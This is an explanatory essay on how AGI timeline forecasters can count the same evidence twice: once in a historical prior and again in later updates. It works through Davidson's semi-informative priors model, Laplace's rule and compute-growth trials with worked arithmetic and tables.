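# Double counting evidence already built into a historical prior when forecasting AI

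## Historical priors, updates and counting a fact twice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Because AGI is unprecedented, it has no track record, so forecasters often start with how frequently comparable things happened in the past. They use that frequency as a starting probability, then adjust it for what people know about AI in particular. Double counting occurs when they adjust for a fact that had already shaped the starting probability.

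Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AGI arrives within fifteen years. She has two lists of past technical projects. The first covers ambitious projects of every kind, and 10% of them succeeded within fifteen years. The second covers only projects in fields that were advancing quickly at the time, and 25% of them succeeded within fifteen years. She picks the second list because AI is advancing quickly, then raises her estimate from 25% to 50% for the same reason. Either step would be defensible alone, but together they count the speed of AI progress twice. The 25% already reflects that speed, so she has no new evidence for the increase.

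### Priors, updates and odds

Each of her lists is a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. When she adopts it as her own probability, it becomes her *prior*, the probability she holds before considering a further piece of evidence. The *update* is the change she makes in response to that evidence, and the *posterior* is the resulting probability.

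How far to update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then takes this form:

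posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The blogger dynomight gives a small example in *good if make prior after data instead of before*. A reader believes that 25% of the blog's posts are good, which is odds of 1 to 3. He opens a new post and finds the first lines mildly promising, 1.5 times as likely to appear in a good post as in a worthless one. Multiplying gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Also raising the 25% because he liked those lines would be a mistake dynomight calls "double-counting", since the ratio of 1.5 already accounts for them.

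The AGI forecaster made this mistake in the opposite order. Suppose rapid progress is three times as probable if AGI is less than fifteen years away as it is otherwise. The general list would have given her a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%, which is the right answer. She had already made this update implicitly by choosing the second list, which put her at 25%. She then multiplied the odds by 3 again, which raised them to 9 to 9, or 50%.

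The error multiplies her odds by 3 wherever she starts, but its effect on her probability depends on the starting point. It turns 1% into about 3%, and 90% into about 96%. The probability changes most in the middle of the range, where a forecaster can go from thinking something unlikely to thinking it as likely as not.

### The second fact

Forecasters usually add a related fact rather than repeat the same one word for word, and they then have to judge how much of the related fact is new.

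The rule appears in a general treatment of belief revision by Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*. His notation has a place for background information, meaning whatever the person already knows, and the same background stands behind both the prior and the likelihood ratio. Call the hypothesis H, the fact that the prior already contains E1, and the new fact E2. By the product rule of probability, the chance of seeing both facts if H is true is P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H), where the upright bar means "given". The same holds if H is false. Dividing one product by the other shows that the likelihood ratio for the two facts together is the ratio for E1 multiplied by this:

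P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not H)

This is the *conditional likelihood ratio* of E2, which is how many times more probable E2 is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given E1. A forecaster whose prior already includes E1 should multiply the prior odds by this ratio. Using the ratio E2 would have on its own gives the wrong answer unless the two ratios are equal.

At one extreme E2 is simply E1 again. Given E1, the probability of E1 is 1 whether or not H is true, so the conditional ratio is 1 and the forecaster stays at 25%. (The same arithmetic lies behind a puzzle for philosophers, the problem of old evidence, which *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* illustrates with the orbit of Mercury, a fact astronomers knew long before general relativity explained it.)

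At the other extreme there is no overlap, and E2 keeps its full ratio. Heckerman's condition for this, which statisticians call conditional independence, is that once we know whether H is true, learning E1 doesn't change the probability of E2. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning for forensic work, gives the example of drawing balls from a box of unknown contents. Someone draws a white ball, which makes one theory of the contents thirteen times as credible as its rival. They put the ball back, shake the box, and draw white again. The first draw doesn't influence the second, so the factors multiply and the odds reach 169 to 1. If they had only described the first draw again, the odds would have stayed at 13 to 1.

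Most facts about AI are partly built into the historical prior and partly new. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) borrows an illustration from Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. He learns nothing from the second copy. He would learn a little from a different paper that took the story from the same wire service, since a second editor thought it fit to print, but less than from a paper with its own reporter on the scene.

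For the middle case, suppose the forecaster's 25% already reflects several years of fast progress (E1), and a new model then breaks a set of records (E2). Without considering E1, the probability of E2 might be 60% if AGI is near and 20% if it is not, a ratio of 3. But fast progress makes new records more likely in either case, so given E1 the probabilities might be 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2. The correct posterior is then 40%. Using the ratio of 3 gives 50%, which is too high. Ignoring the new result to avoid counting it twice leaves the forecast at 25%, a larger error.

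The conditional ratio often lies between 1 and the full ratio, but it doesn't have to. Shiller and colleagues mention theories on which two features bear on a question only in combination, so finding the second counts for more once the first is known. A fact can also point the other way once another is known. For example, a modest gain on a benchmark looks encouraging by itself, but rather disappointing to someone who has just heard that the developer spent ten times as much on training. The forecaster therefore has to consider the particular pair of facts she has, rather than apply a flat discount for overlap.

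Accounting for dependence between pieces of evidence is laborious, and people skip it. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, observes that evaluators often combine evidence naively, by assuming conditional independence, and studies how neglecting the dependencies affects the likelihood ratio. Shiller and colleagues make the same assumption in a model that estimates whether various systems are conscious from 206 indicators, many of which reflect capabilities with a common cause. They call the assumption unrealistic and warn that it risks double counting, but they kept it because the alternative was harder to compute and would have required them to specify how the indicators depend on one another. They think the model's structure partly limits the double counting, since related indicators affect the result only through a shared intermediate property.

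An informal forecast has no such structure to limit the errors, which compound quickly. For example, a forecaster might start at 10% and update on three facts that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 on their own but are all symptoms of the same underlying trend. If she treats them as independent, she arrives at 75%, although the right answer is 25% if they overlap completely.

### Why forecasters miss it

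In a textbook problem, the prior comes first and the data come later, so nobody confuses them. But AI forecasters already know years of AI news when they choose their priors.

A prior stated as a single number doesn't show which evidence went into it. *A defense of Columbo* points out that starting with one theory thirteen times as credible as another is exactly equivalent to starting with even odds and then seeing evidence worth a factor of 13. This equivalence lets a forecaster use today's posterior as tomorrow's prior, but it also makes the forecast harder to check. A 25% prior taken from a broad survey of history looks the same as one that began at 10% and was raised to 25% because of recent progress, but only the second already includes the evidence of that progress.

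Facts about AI most easily enter a historical prior through the choice of reference class. Counting the successes in a list of cases is close to observation, but deciding which cases belong on the list is a judgment. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting from base rates, points out that a forecaster must first choose a class using some pre-existing idea of similarity. For AI, that idea comes from what the forecaster already knows about AI. Somebody impressed by recent systems will find electrification a natural comparison, while somebody unimpressed may think of fusion power. Both can then honestly compute a base rate from their cases, but neither is likely to write down which facts about AI made those cases seem similar.

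Even an unusually careful forecast runs into the problem of double counting. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tries to build a prior from very little information. He asks what probability of AGI a person should hold after being isolated since 1956, with only annual updates on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI exists yet. The thought experiment is a good way to exclude other news, but Davidson himself had not been isolated. He writes that he sometimes used his judgment of what final probability was reasonable to constrain the forecast's inputs, going back and forth until the two agreed. That judgment could draw on anything a well-informed person knew in 2021.

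Davidson's method left plenty of room for judgment. He derived both a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50 for success in the first year of research from a single class, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He calls his choices of class subjective, and Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), repeats that the result depends heavily on a "subjective selection of reference classes". This doesn't prove that he counted anything twice. He offers the result as a prior to be revised with further evidence, so the risk is mostly that readers will adjust his number for something that may have helped to set it.

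A forecaster could try to avoid double counting by starting with a prior that contains no evidence. Shiller and colleagues come close to this. They give every system they study, whether a human, a chicken or a 1960s chatbot, the same one-in-six prior probability of consciousness, so that only the indicators count as evidence. But the final probabilities then depend heavily on a figure they do not claim is correct, and they advise readers to trust the comparisons between systems more than the absolute values. This is a serious drawback for an AGI forecaster who wants an absolute probability and went to history for an informed starting point.

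Looking at the evidence first can also be reasonable. Dynomight argues that on messy questions nobody can foresee which distinctions will matter, and gives the example of aliens. Someone who starts with even odds that aliens are visiting Earth, and judges the blurry videos and pilots' reports equally probable either way, stays at 50%. But they could divide the possibilities more finely, giving 9% to a world without aliens where people are prone to imagine such things, 1% to aliens who allow only blurry videos, and the remaining 90% to possibilities that fit the reports badly. The prior for aliens is still 50%, but the posterior drops to 10%. Hardly anyone would have thought of those categories before seeing the reports. So Dynomight recommends using the data to find the categories, then estimating how probable each would have seemed without the data.

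A commenter on the post objected that a prior which depends on the data no longer obeys the laws of probability, and said one can usually avoid the problem by exploring one part of the data and testing on the rest. That seems right when the data come as a long table. But the history of AI is a single sequence of events that every forecaster has already seen, so forecasters are left with dynomight's exercise of imagining that they haven't seen the data. People do this imperfectly, and in AI forecasting they seldom explain how they did it.

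Double counting can bias a forecast toward late dates as easily as early ones. If a forecaster would have started at 25%, and a discouraging fact, perhaps a long run of failed predictions about AI, has a likelihood ratio of one third, counting the fact once brings him to 10%. If he uses it to choose a pessimistic reference class with a base rate of 10%, and then lowers the forecast again for the same failed predictions, he ends below 4%. Davidson distinguishes two reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive in the next year: ambitious research projects usually take a long time, and decades of work have not produced it so far. A forecaster can use both, as long as he did not also use the decades without AGI to judge how hard the project looked at the start.

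## Counting the absence of AGI so far twice

The decades without AGI can lower a forecast in two ways. A forecaster can count each past year of research as a failed attempt, or she can let the long wait raise her initial estimate of how hard the problem is. Davidson's model is useful for measuring the error from doing both, because it keeps the initial estimate and the later failures as separate numbers. He estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, given that none existed at the end of 2020. His estimates date from 2021 and are not current forecasts, but the arithmetic still holds.

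### Laplace's rule

The model grew out of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a run of past successes and failures. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last ten days wants to know how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and that before any observations all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The answer is then 11/12, which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if the observer adds two imaginary earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without.

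For AGI, the observations are years of research instead of days. The field conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 years without success by the end of 2020. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes one success in 66 observations, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The annual chance falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of at least one success in the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

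Davidson thinks this is much too high because the rule starts from too optimistic an estimate. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. With one-year trials, the Dartmouth researchers should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91% probability. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit: it is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. The rule ignores what people already knew in 1956 about how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. Only observed failures lower its estimate for next year, and 64 failures are too few to make up for the 50% starting point.

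### The four inputs

Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster can choose.

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. His central value is 1/300, which he takes from historical comparisons.
- The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly the forecaster abandons that first estimate as failures accumulate. A small number means she was unsure of it and will move a long way.
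- The *start date* is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The *trial definition* is what counts as one attempt. In the simplest version it is a calendar year, though he also uses growth in research effort and in computing power.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v and the number of observed failures as n. The forecaster then starts with v imaginary successes among N × v imaginary observations. Adding n real failures leaves v successes among N × v + n observations. Dividing through by v gives her estimate for the next trial:

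E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here p is the true but unknown chance of success per trial, and E(p) is its expected value. Laplace's rule is the special case where N = 2 and v = 1.

To choose v, the number of virtual successes, Davidson imagines a person who starts with a 1/100 chance of AGI in the next year and then watches fifty years of research fail. If v is 0.1, her estimate for the next year falls to 1/600, which he thinks is much too large a drop. If v is 10, it falls only to 1/105. If v is 1, it falls to 1/150, which seems about right to him. He favours values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

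In the central calendar-year case, N is 300, v is 1 and n is 64, so the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The probability that all sixteen trials from 2021 through 2036 fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as the best-guess first-trial probability. That figure appears to be the formula's output, the chance of AGI by 2036, rather than the first-trial probability that went in, which was 1/300. Entering 4% in the formula would give about 15% for 2036.

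### Failures hidden in the first-trial probability

The 4.2% is correct only if the forecaster would have chosen 1/300 without knowing about the 64 failures. Suppose instead that she looked at the history of AI since 1956, noticed that it had not produced AGI, and estimated the annual chance at 1/300. Her estimate is then already one for 2021 that takes the failures into account, so n should be zero, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/315, or 5.1%. If she enters 64 failures anyway, she counts them twice and gets 4.2%. If she had chosen 1/100 in the same way, the correct chance would be 16/115, or 13.9%, and double counting would lower it to 8.9%.

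A reader can't tell from the 1/300 alone whether it already accounts for the failures so far, and the same is true of any prior stated as a single number. Davidson points out that someone who started at 1/10 and saw ten failures has the same estimate today as someone who started at 1/20 and saw none, and that both will respond identically to any later failure.

The table applies the formula to four first-trial probabilities, each with one virtual success. A forecaster who double counts reports the third column when she should report the fourth.

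| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 straight failures | AGI by 2036 if she chose it without the failures in mind | AGI by 2036 if she chose it with them in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 1/200 | 76% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The error shrinks as the first-trial probability falls. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance each year was already 94% sure that it would not arrive in 64 years. Its absence should therefore change her forecast only slightly, and counting that absence twice does little harm. In the formula, adding 64 to 1,000 is a much smaller proportional change than adding 64 to 100.

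The number of virtual successes also matters. With 0.5 instead of 1, each failure counts twice as much, including any the forecaster enters by mistake. At 1/100, the right answer would then be 13.1%, and double counting would cut it to 6.4%.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether her estimate already includes the failures can use the formula to calculate the starting estimate it implies. If her estimate for next year is 1/100 with the failures included, then with one virtual success she must have started at 1/36, which implies even odds of AGI by about 1991. She can then ask whether a sensible person in 1956 would have believed this. If not, either 1/100 is too high as a current estimate, or it was really her view of the problem at the outset and she still needs to update it on the failures.

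The same check exposes a mistake people sometimes make at the pessimistic end, which is to defend a very low probability by saying that researchers have been trying for a long time without success. With one virtual success, 64 failures bring a forecaster down to 1/1000 only if she started at 1/936, so nearly all her pessimism must have been there before the first failure. This fits Davidson's conclusion that a chance of AGI much below 5% by 2036 has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability. If she has no other reason for choosing 1/1000, she has given the failures far more weight than they have in the model, and her error is larger than the small gap in the table's last row suggests.

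A forecaster can also count failures twice through her choice of start date. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Davidson tests this idea by weighting earlier years by the pace of technological progress, and finds the equivalent of 139 trials before 1956. If a forecaster starts in 5000 BC with a probability of 1/100 per trial, those 139 failures lower it to 1/239 by 1956, and she ends with a 5.0% chance of AGI by 2036. She gets the same result by starting in 1956 at 1/239. If she uses 1/239 but still starts in 5000 BC, she counts the early failures twice and gets 3.5%.

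### Weights on rival models

Since Davidson is unsure which inputs are right, his final estimate is a weighted average over several versions of the model. The failures also affect these weights, because a version that gave a high probability to AGI before 2020 should lose weight to versions that gave it a lower probability.

He explains this with a red button. A hidden coin toss has set the probability that each press makes a popping sound to either 80% or 1%, so the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the 1% setting looks much more likely, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%. Someone who still gave the two settings equal weight would put it at 40.5%.

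Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and that the button never makes one. The chance of hearing nothing in three presses must then be at least 50%, because the second theory guarantees silence. But if he keeps the weights fixed after each silent press, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is only 42%. Davidson says he first thought revising the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through examples like this one.

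For AGI, he puts equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years without AGI, these versions give chances of about 18%, 9% and 1.5% that it arrives by 2036, which average 9.5% with equal weights. But the first version gave only a 12% chance of 64 years without AGI, while the others gave 61% and 94%. Multiplying the equal weights by these chances and rescaling them to add up to one gives new weights of about 7%, 36% and 56%, which lower the average to 5.4%.

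This calculation uses the failures to update both the annual chance within each version and the weights across versions, but this is not double counting. A version's weight is the probability that it is right, and its annual chance is the probability of AGI in a given year if it is right. Applying Bayes' rule once to the whole set changes both, and leaving out either change gives the wrong answer.

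Double counting happens when the initial weights already reflect the failure to develop AGI so far. A forecaster in 2021 might give 1/10 very little initial weight because, if 1/10 were correct, AGI would probably have arrived by then. Suppose she starts with weights of 7%, 36% and 56% for this reason, then updates them on the same failure. The weight on 1/10 falls to about 1%, and the forecast falls to 3.9%. Davidson explicitly says that the initial weights should ignore the failure to develop AGI by 2020, so forecasters should not give a version less initial weight for having predicted early success.

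A less obvious overlap involves the number of virtual successes. A forecaster may have chosen this number by deciding how far a century of failure should lower her estimate. If she then spreads her weight over several versions of the prior, updating the weights lowers the estimate further. In Davidson's example, a single version with 0.5 virtual successes falls from 1/300 to 1/500 after a hundred failures, while an even mix of 1/200 and 1/600, which also starts at 1/300, falls to 1/550. Raising the virtual successes to 0.65 restores the intended drop. The correction is small, but a forecaster who has already decided how much the failures should count in total needs to make it.

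Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% probability to the rival hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and otherwise uses a first-trial probability of 1/100. Updating on the 64 failures raises the 20% to 29%, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 6.3%, compared with 8.9% if she gave impossibility no weight. But if she chose 20% because of those decades of failure, she should have kept it at 20%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7.2%.

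Davidson comes closest to breaking his own rule here, because he considers the effect of the 64 failures while choosing a first-trial probability that is supposed to precede them. If that probability is 1/10, the failures raise the weight on AGI being impossible from 20% to 67%. He finds so large a shift implausible, and counts it heavily against any first-trial probability above 1/20 and slightly against any above 1/100.

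This is defensible if he means it as a thought experiment. Someone in 1956 could have asked what she would conclude after 64 years without AGI, found that she still wouldn't think it was probably impossible, and realised that she had never really believed in 1/10. She would not have used any facts about the future. The argument goes wrong only if the 67% seems implausible because of what people knew about AI in 2021, since the prior would then include recent evidence. Either way the effect is small, because the argument lowers the top of his range and his 1/300 rests on other grounds. Even if the 1/300 already reflected all 64 failures, the calendar-year estimate would be too low by less than one percentage point.

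### Assuming no AGI by 2025

The model takes no account of what AI systems can do, so it gives AGI some chance of arriving in 2021, the first year it forecasts. Davidson suggests that a reader who looks at the systems of the day and rules out AGI in the next five years could assume that it has also failed to appear by the end of 2025. This cuts his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

In the calendar-year case, the step turns five of the sixteen remaining trials into failures, and the chance of AGI falls from 16/379 (4.2%) to 11/379 (2.9%). Nearly all of the drop comes from removing five years in which AGI might have arrived, since the chance of AGI in the next trial hardly changes, from 1/364 to 1/369. The central estimate falls by a larger proportion, partly because it is a weighted average of different versions, and the extra failures shift weight towards the more sceptical ones.

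Suppose a reader halves the 4.6% because current systems are far from AGI. She has counted that fact twice, since it was already the reason for assuming five more failures. The mistake is easy to make because Davidson and Epoch AI both list as a weakness of the framework that its near-term probabilities are too high, given that existing systems are much less capable than AGI. That criticism applies to the 8.0%, which the reader already lowered to 4.6% to account for it.

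The gap between current systems and AGI could still be evidence about the years after 2025. Davidson thinks the size and duration of a forecaster's adjustment should depend on how large the gap is, how slowly systems are improving, how steady she expects progress to be, and how much she trusts her judgment on these points. If she concludes that the gap rules out AGI until 2030, she can move the cut-off to 2030, which lowers the calendar-year figure to 6/379, or 1.6%. If she thinks it only makes AGI less likely in the late 2020s, she can lower the probabilities for those years and leave those for the 2030s unchanged. Either adjustment replaces the original one, so she shouldn't apply a further general discount as well.

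The end of 2025 has since passed without AGI, which was still an assumption in 2021. A forecaster who starts from 4.6% today has already counted that evidence.

### The reviews

The academic reviewers were the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Davidson published their reviews with his responses.

Reviewers proposed other historical comparisons for setting the first-trial probability, including hard business problems, the time between a technology's conception and its realisation, and what Davidson lists as "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. He replied that he wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would produce. Using the ancient ambitions risks counting AGI's absence twice. A forecaster may think they match AGI well because it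 too has resisted a long effort, and in that case the 64 failures have already influenced her choice.

Hájek and Strasser tied the number of virtual successes to the historical comparisons, and Davidson adopted the idea. If AGI closely resembles one group of projects, and those projects were all about equally hard, a forecaster can be confident of her first estimate and should use more virtual successes. If it loosely resembles several groups that differ in difficulty, she should use fewer. Her choice of comparisons therefore determines both her first estimate and how much the failures lower it.

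Another objection is that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, because later work builds on earlier work and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson discusses this at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. He answers that his results depend much more on the choice of inputs than on the assumption of independent trials, and he expects other reasonable models with the same inputs to agree within a factor of two.

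To test this, he tries a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He had already allowed for this difficulty when he chose 1/300, so he holds the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed instead of lowering it again. With two required achievements, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, because the new model moves probability from the early decades to later ones. Lowering the forecast because AGI has many parts would repeat an adjustment he already made in choosing 1/300.

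Halpern was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. One probability cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin whose bias is unknown, since both get 50%. He acknowledged that weighting several priors partly addresses this. The number of virtual successes also helps, because it lets a confident forecaster and an unsure one update differently on the same run of failures. But a reader who sees only the final 8% cannot tell how confident the forecaster was.

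Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while other papers force readers to dig for assumptions scattered throughout. This complaint is fair about how Davidson's report handles past failures to develop AGI. The rule that initial weights must ignore those failures comes late in the report, in a section on extensions to the model. Davidson's use of the failures to limit the first-trial probability appears in a footnote and again in the discussion of impossibility.

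## Growth in compute and research effort

Counting one trial per calendar year treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts at AGI, although many more people worked on AI in 2020 and had far more powerful computers. Davidson therefore tries two other trial definitions. One is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years devoted to AI. The other is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation (compute) that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The faster these inputs grow, the more trials occur each year.

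In the report for Open Philanthropy, the central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar-year trials, 8% with researcher-year trials and 15% with compute trials. Accounting for growth in inputs can therefore almost quadruple the forecast, even without considering what AI systems can do. A forecaster who starts from 15% and raises it because compute is growing fast counts that growth twice. The 8% estimate can also involve double counting, because the past projects behind the calendar-year estimate had growing workforces too.

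### Turning growth into trials

Davidson defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This allows for diminishing returns. He derives the definition from an economic model of research by Charles Jones and the assumption that each 1% advance in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. He rejects defining a trial as one researcher-year because, in an exponentially growing field, a forecaster who used that definition would be as confident of success in the coming year after a thousand years of failure as she was before.

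A total that grows by 4.3% a year produces about 4.2 trials a year, and one that grows by 11% produces about 10.5. To find the probability for each trial, Davidson asks how fast research effort was already growing in the world that the calendar-year prior describes. He calls this rate g_exp, for expected growth, and the actual growth rate of AI research g_act. He sets the first-trial probability so that the researcher-year forecast would equal the calendar-year one if AI research had grown at g_exp. The forecast is higher if g_act exceeds g_exp and lower if g_act is below it.

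The two rates determine how many ordinary years of research fit into one year of AI research:

r = ln(1 + g_act) / ln(1 + g_exp)

With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a 1956 start, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then

16r / (299 + 80r)

This formula follows from Davidson's method and reproduces his results, though it doesn't appear in his report. The 16 is the number of years from 2021 through 2036, the 80 is those 16 years plus the 64 years of failure before them, and the 299 comes from the first-trial probability. When r is 1, the formula gives the calendar-year answer of 4.2%.

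He mainly uses 4.3% for g_exp, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for g_act, based on the growth of peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. These rates make r about 2.5, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 159 ordinary years and the next 16 count as 40. The forecast is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8.0%.

Fast growth therefore adds past failures as well as future chances of success. A forecaster who applies the growth only to the years after 2020 gets 9.8%, because she counts the extra chances but not the extra failures. Even with unlimited growth, the formula gives at most 16/80, or 20%, the same as Laplace's rule.

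Davidson finds that a recent speed-up in AI research, which a forecaster might argue for, would make little difference. He compares growth of 16% throughout with growth of 11% until 2020 and 16% afterwards. Slower past growth means fewer failures, but also fewer trials after 2020, because the total number of researcher-years responds slowly to faster hiring.

### Growth already in the base rate

This method prevents double counting only if g_exp is right. Davidson writes that g_exp would ideally be the average growth of the research efforts he used to choose the calendar-year prior. He instead uses the growth of US research as a whole, and acknowledges that any choice is somewhat arbitrary because fields differ so much.

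He also suggests that 4.3% may be too low, because large fields dominate the national total. The total could grow at 4.3% with a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones at 8%. If the comparison projects mostly came from small fields, their typical growth would be closer to 8%. As a conservative alternative, he uses 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields in his source.

The table shows what the formula gives when AI research grows at 11% and the comparison fields grow at different rates.

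| Growth in the comparison fields | r | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/300 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| 8.6% | 1.26 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 11% | 1.00 | 4.2% | 8.9% |

If the base rate came from fields that also grew at 11%, AI research would be typical of them, and the forecast should stay at 4.2%. A forecaster who entered 4.3% anyway would get 8.0%, and the whole increase would be double counting.

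Davidson warns about this double counting when he discusses how to weight the three trial definitions. He says the calendar-year definition deserves more weight if its first-trial probability "already priced in" the growth of researchers and compute. A reader may have expected fast growth when choosing the probability, or may have had in mind other projects whose research effort grew unusually fast. Davidson says he tried to avoid building this growth into his own probability, so he makes no adjustment.

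The 1/300 may still reflect some of that growth. One of his reasons for giving AI research a reasonable chance of success is that several well-funded and prestigious organisations are trying to build AGI, which is at least close to the facts he meant to leave out. But that reason is only that a serious effort exists, and he says he did not consider exactly how large it was. His result with 8.6% is probably the better guide to how much this matters. With that figure, the increase falls from almost four percentage points to less than one.

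Changing the weights is also a rough fix. If the comparison fields grew at 8.6%, the right answer is 5.1%, and a forecaster could reach it by giving a little over three quarters of the weight to the calendar-year version and the rest to the 8.0%. But she would do better to enter 8.6% as g_exp, since she can't find the right weights without doing that calculation first.

### Compute trials

Davidson's first method for compute starts from the researcher-year version and treats X doublings of the largest training compute as worth one doubling of total researcher-years. He uses an X of 5. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings of efficiency in the time researcher-years would have taken to double about once, growing at 11% a year.

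At the expected growth of 4.3% a year, researcher-years take about 16.5 years to double. With an X of 5, each doubling of compute therefore counts as about 3.3 ordinary years of research. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million, and computing had become 100 billion times cheaper since 1956. Compared with what one dollar of computing bought in 1956, the compute used to train GPT-3 was about 59 doublings larger, which counts as about 193 ordinary years of failed trials.

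Davidson assumes that computing will become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If developers also spend $100 million on the largest training run, the period counts as about 37 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI is 37 / (299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. If they spend $100 billion, it counts as about 69 ordinary years, and the chance is 12%. Weighting the two cases equally gives 9.5%, which he rounds to about 10%.

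Moving from 4.2% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If a forecaster then multiplies the odds by 2.5 again because compute is surging, she reaches 22%. With the unrounded 9.5% in place of 10%, the same calculation gives 20%. But that growth is the only reason the forecast rose from 4.2%, so she has counted it twice.

X plays the same role here as g_exp does for researchers. With an X of 5, compute growth of about 23% a year would be ordinary and leave the calendar-year forecast unchanged. With an X of 10, the ordinary growth rate would be 52%. In the $100 million case, the forecast is 13% with an X of 1, 7% with 5 and 4.4% with 10. A forecaster whose comparison fields had rapidly improving equipment should use a higher X, or she will credit AI with an advantage that those fields shared.

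The OpenAI result is evidence about AI, so Davidson admits that his method does not strictly allow it. He treats it as an extra fact given to the person who has been in isolation since 1956. Surprisingly, faster algorithmic progress lowers the compute forecast, because it raises X and so makes each doubling of compute look less important. A forecaster who later raises her estimate because algorithms have improved 44-fold is reusing a fact that already lowered it.

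The spending assumption also overlaps with other evidence. Davidson thinks $100 billion is plausible only if earlier investments show promising and profitable results, so a forecaster who assumes that much spending is also assuming those results. She should therefore expect impressive systems along the way and change her forecast less when they appear.

### Compute growth since 2020

Compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. His two spending cases imply that it would grow by an average factor of about 1.6 or 2.5 a year from 2020 to 2036. *Trends in AI* (2026), an overview of research by Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run it lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

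That is roughly 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3. In the $100 million case, Davidson allowed for a rise of about 2,200 times by 2036, so most of that rise has already happened. This is new information for someone using his 2021 prior, but only to the extent that growth has exceeded his assumptions. If she had learned in 2020 that the $100 billion case was correct, she should have moved from 9.5% to about 12%, far below the 22% she would get by counting the surge twice.

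The forecaster must also count the trials that have failed since. With an X of 5, the increase in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 adds the equivalent of about 35 ordinary years without AGI. If compute then rises only as far as the $100 billion case allows, the remaining chance of AGI by 2036 is about 6%. This isn't a current forecast, but it shows that in this model, past compute growth lowers the estimate because it didn't produce AGI, so only future growth can raise it.

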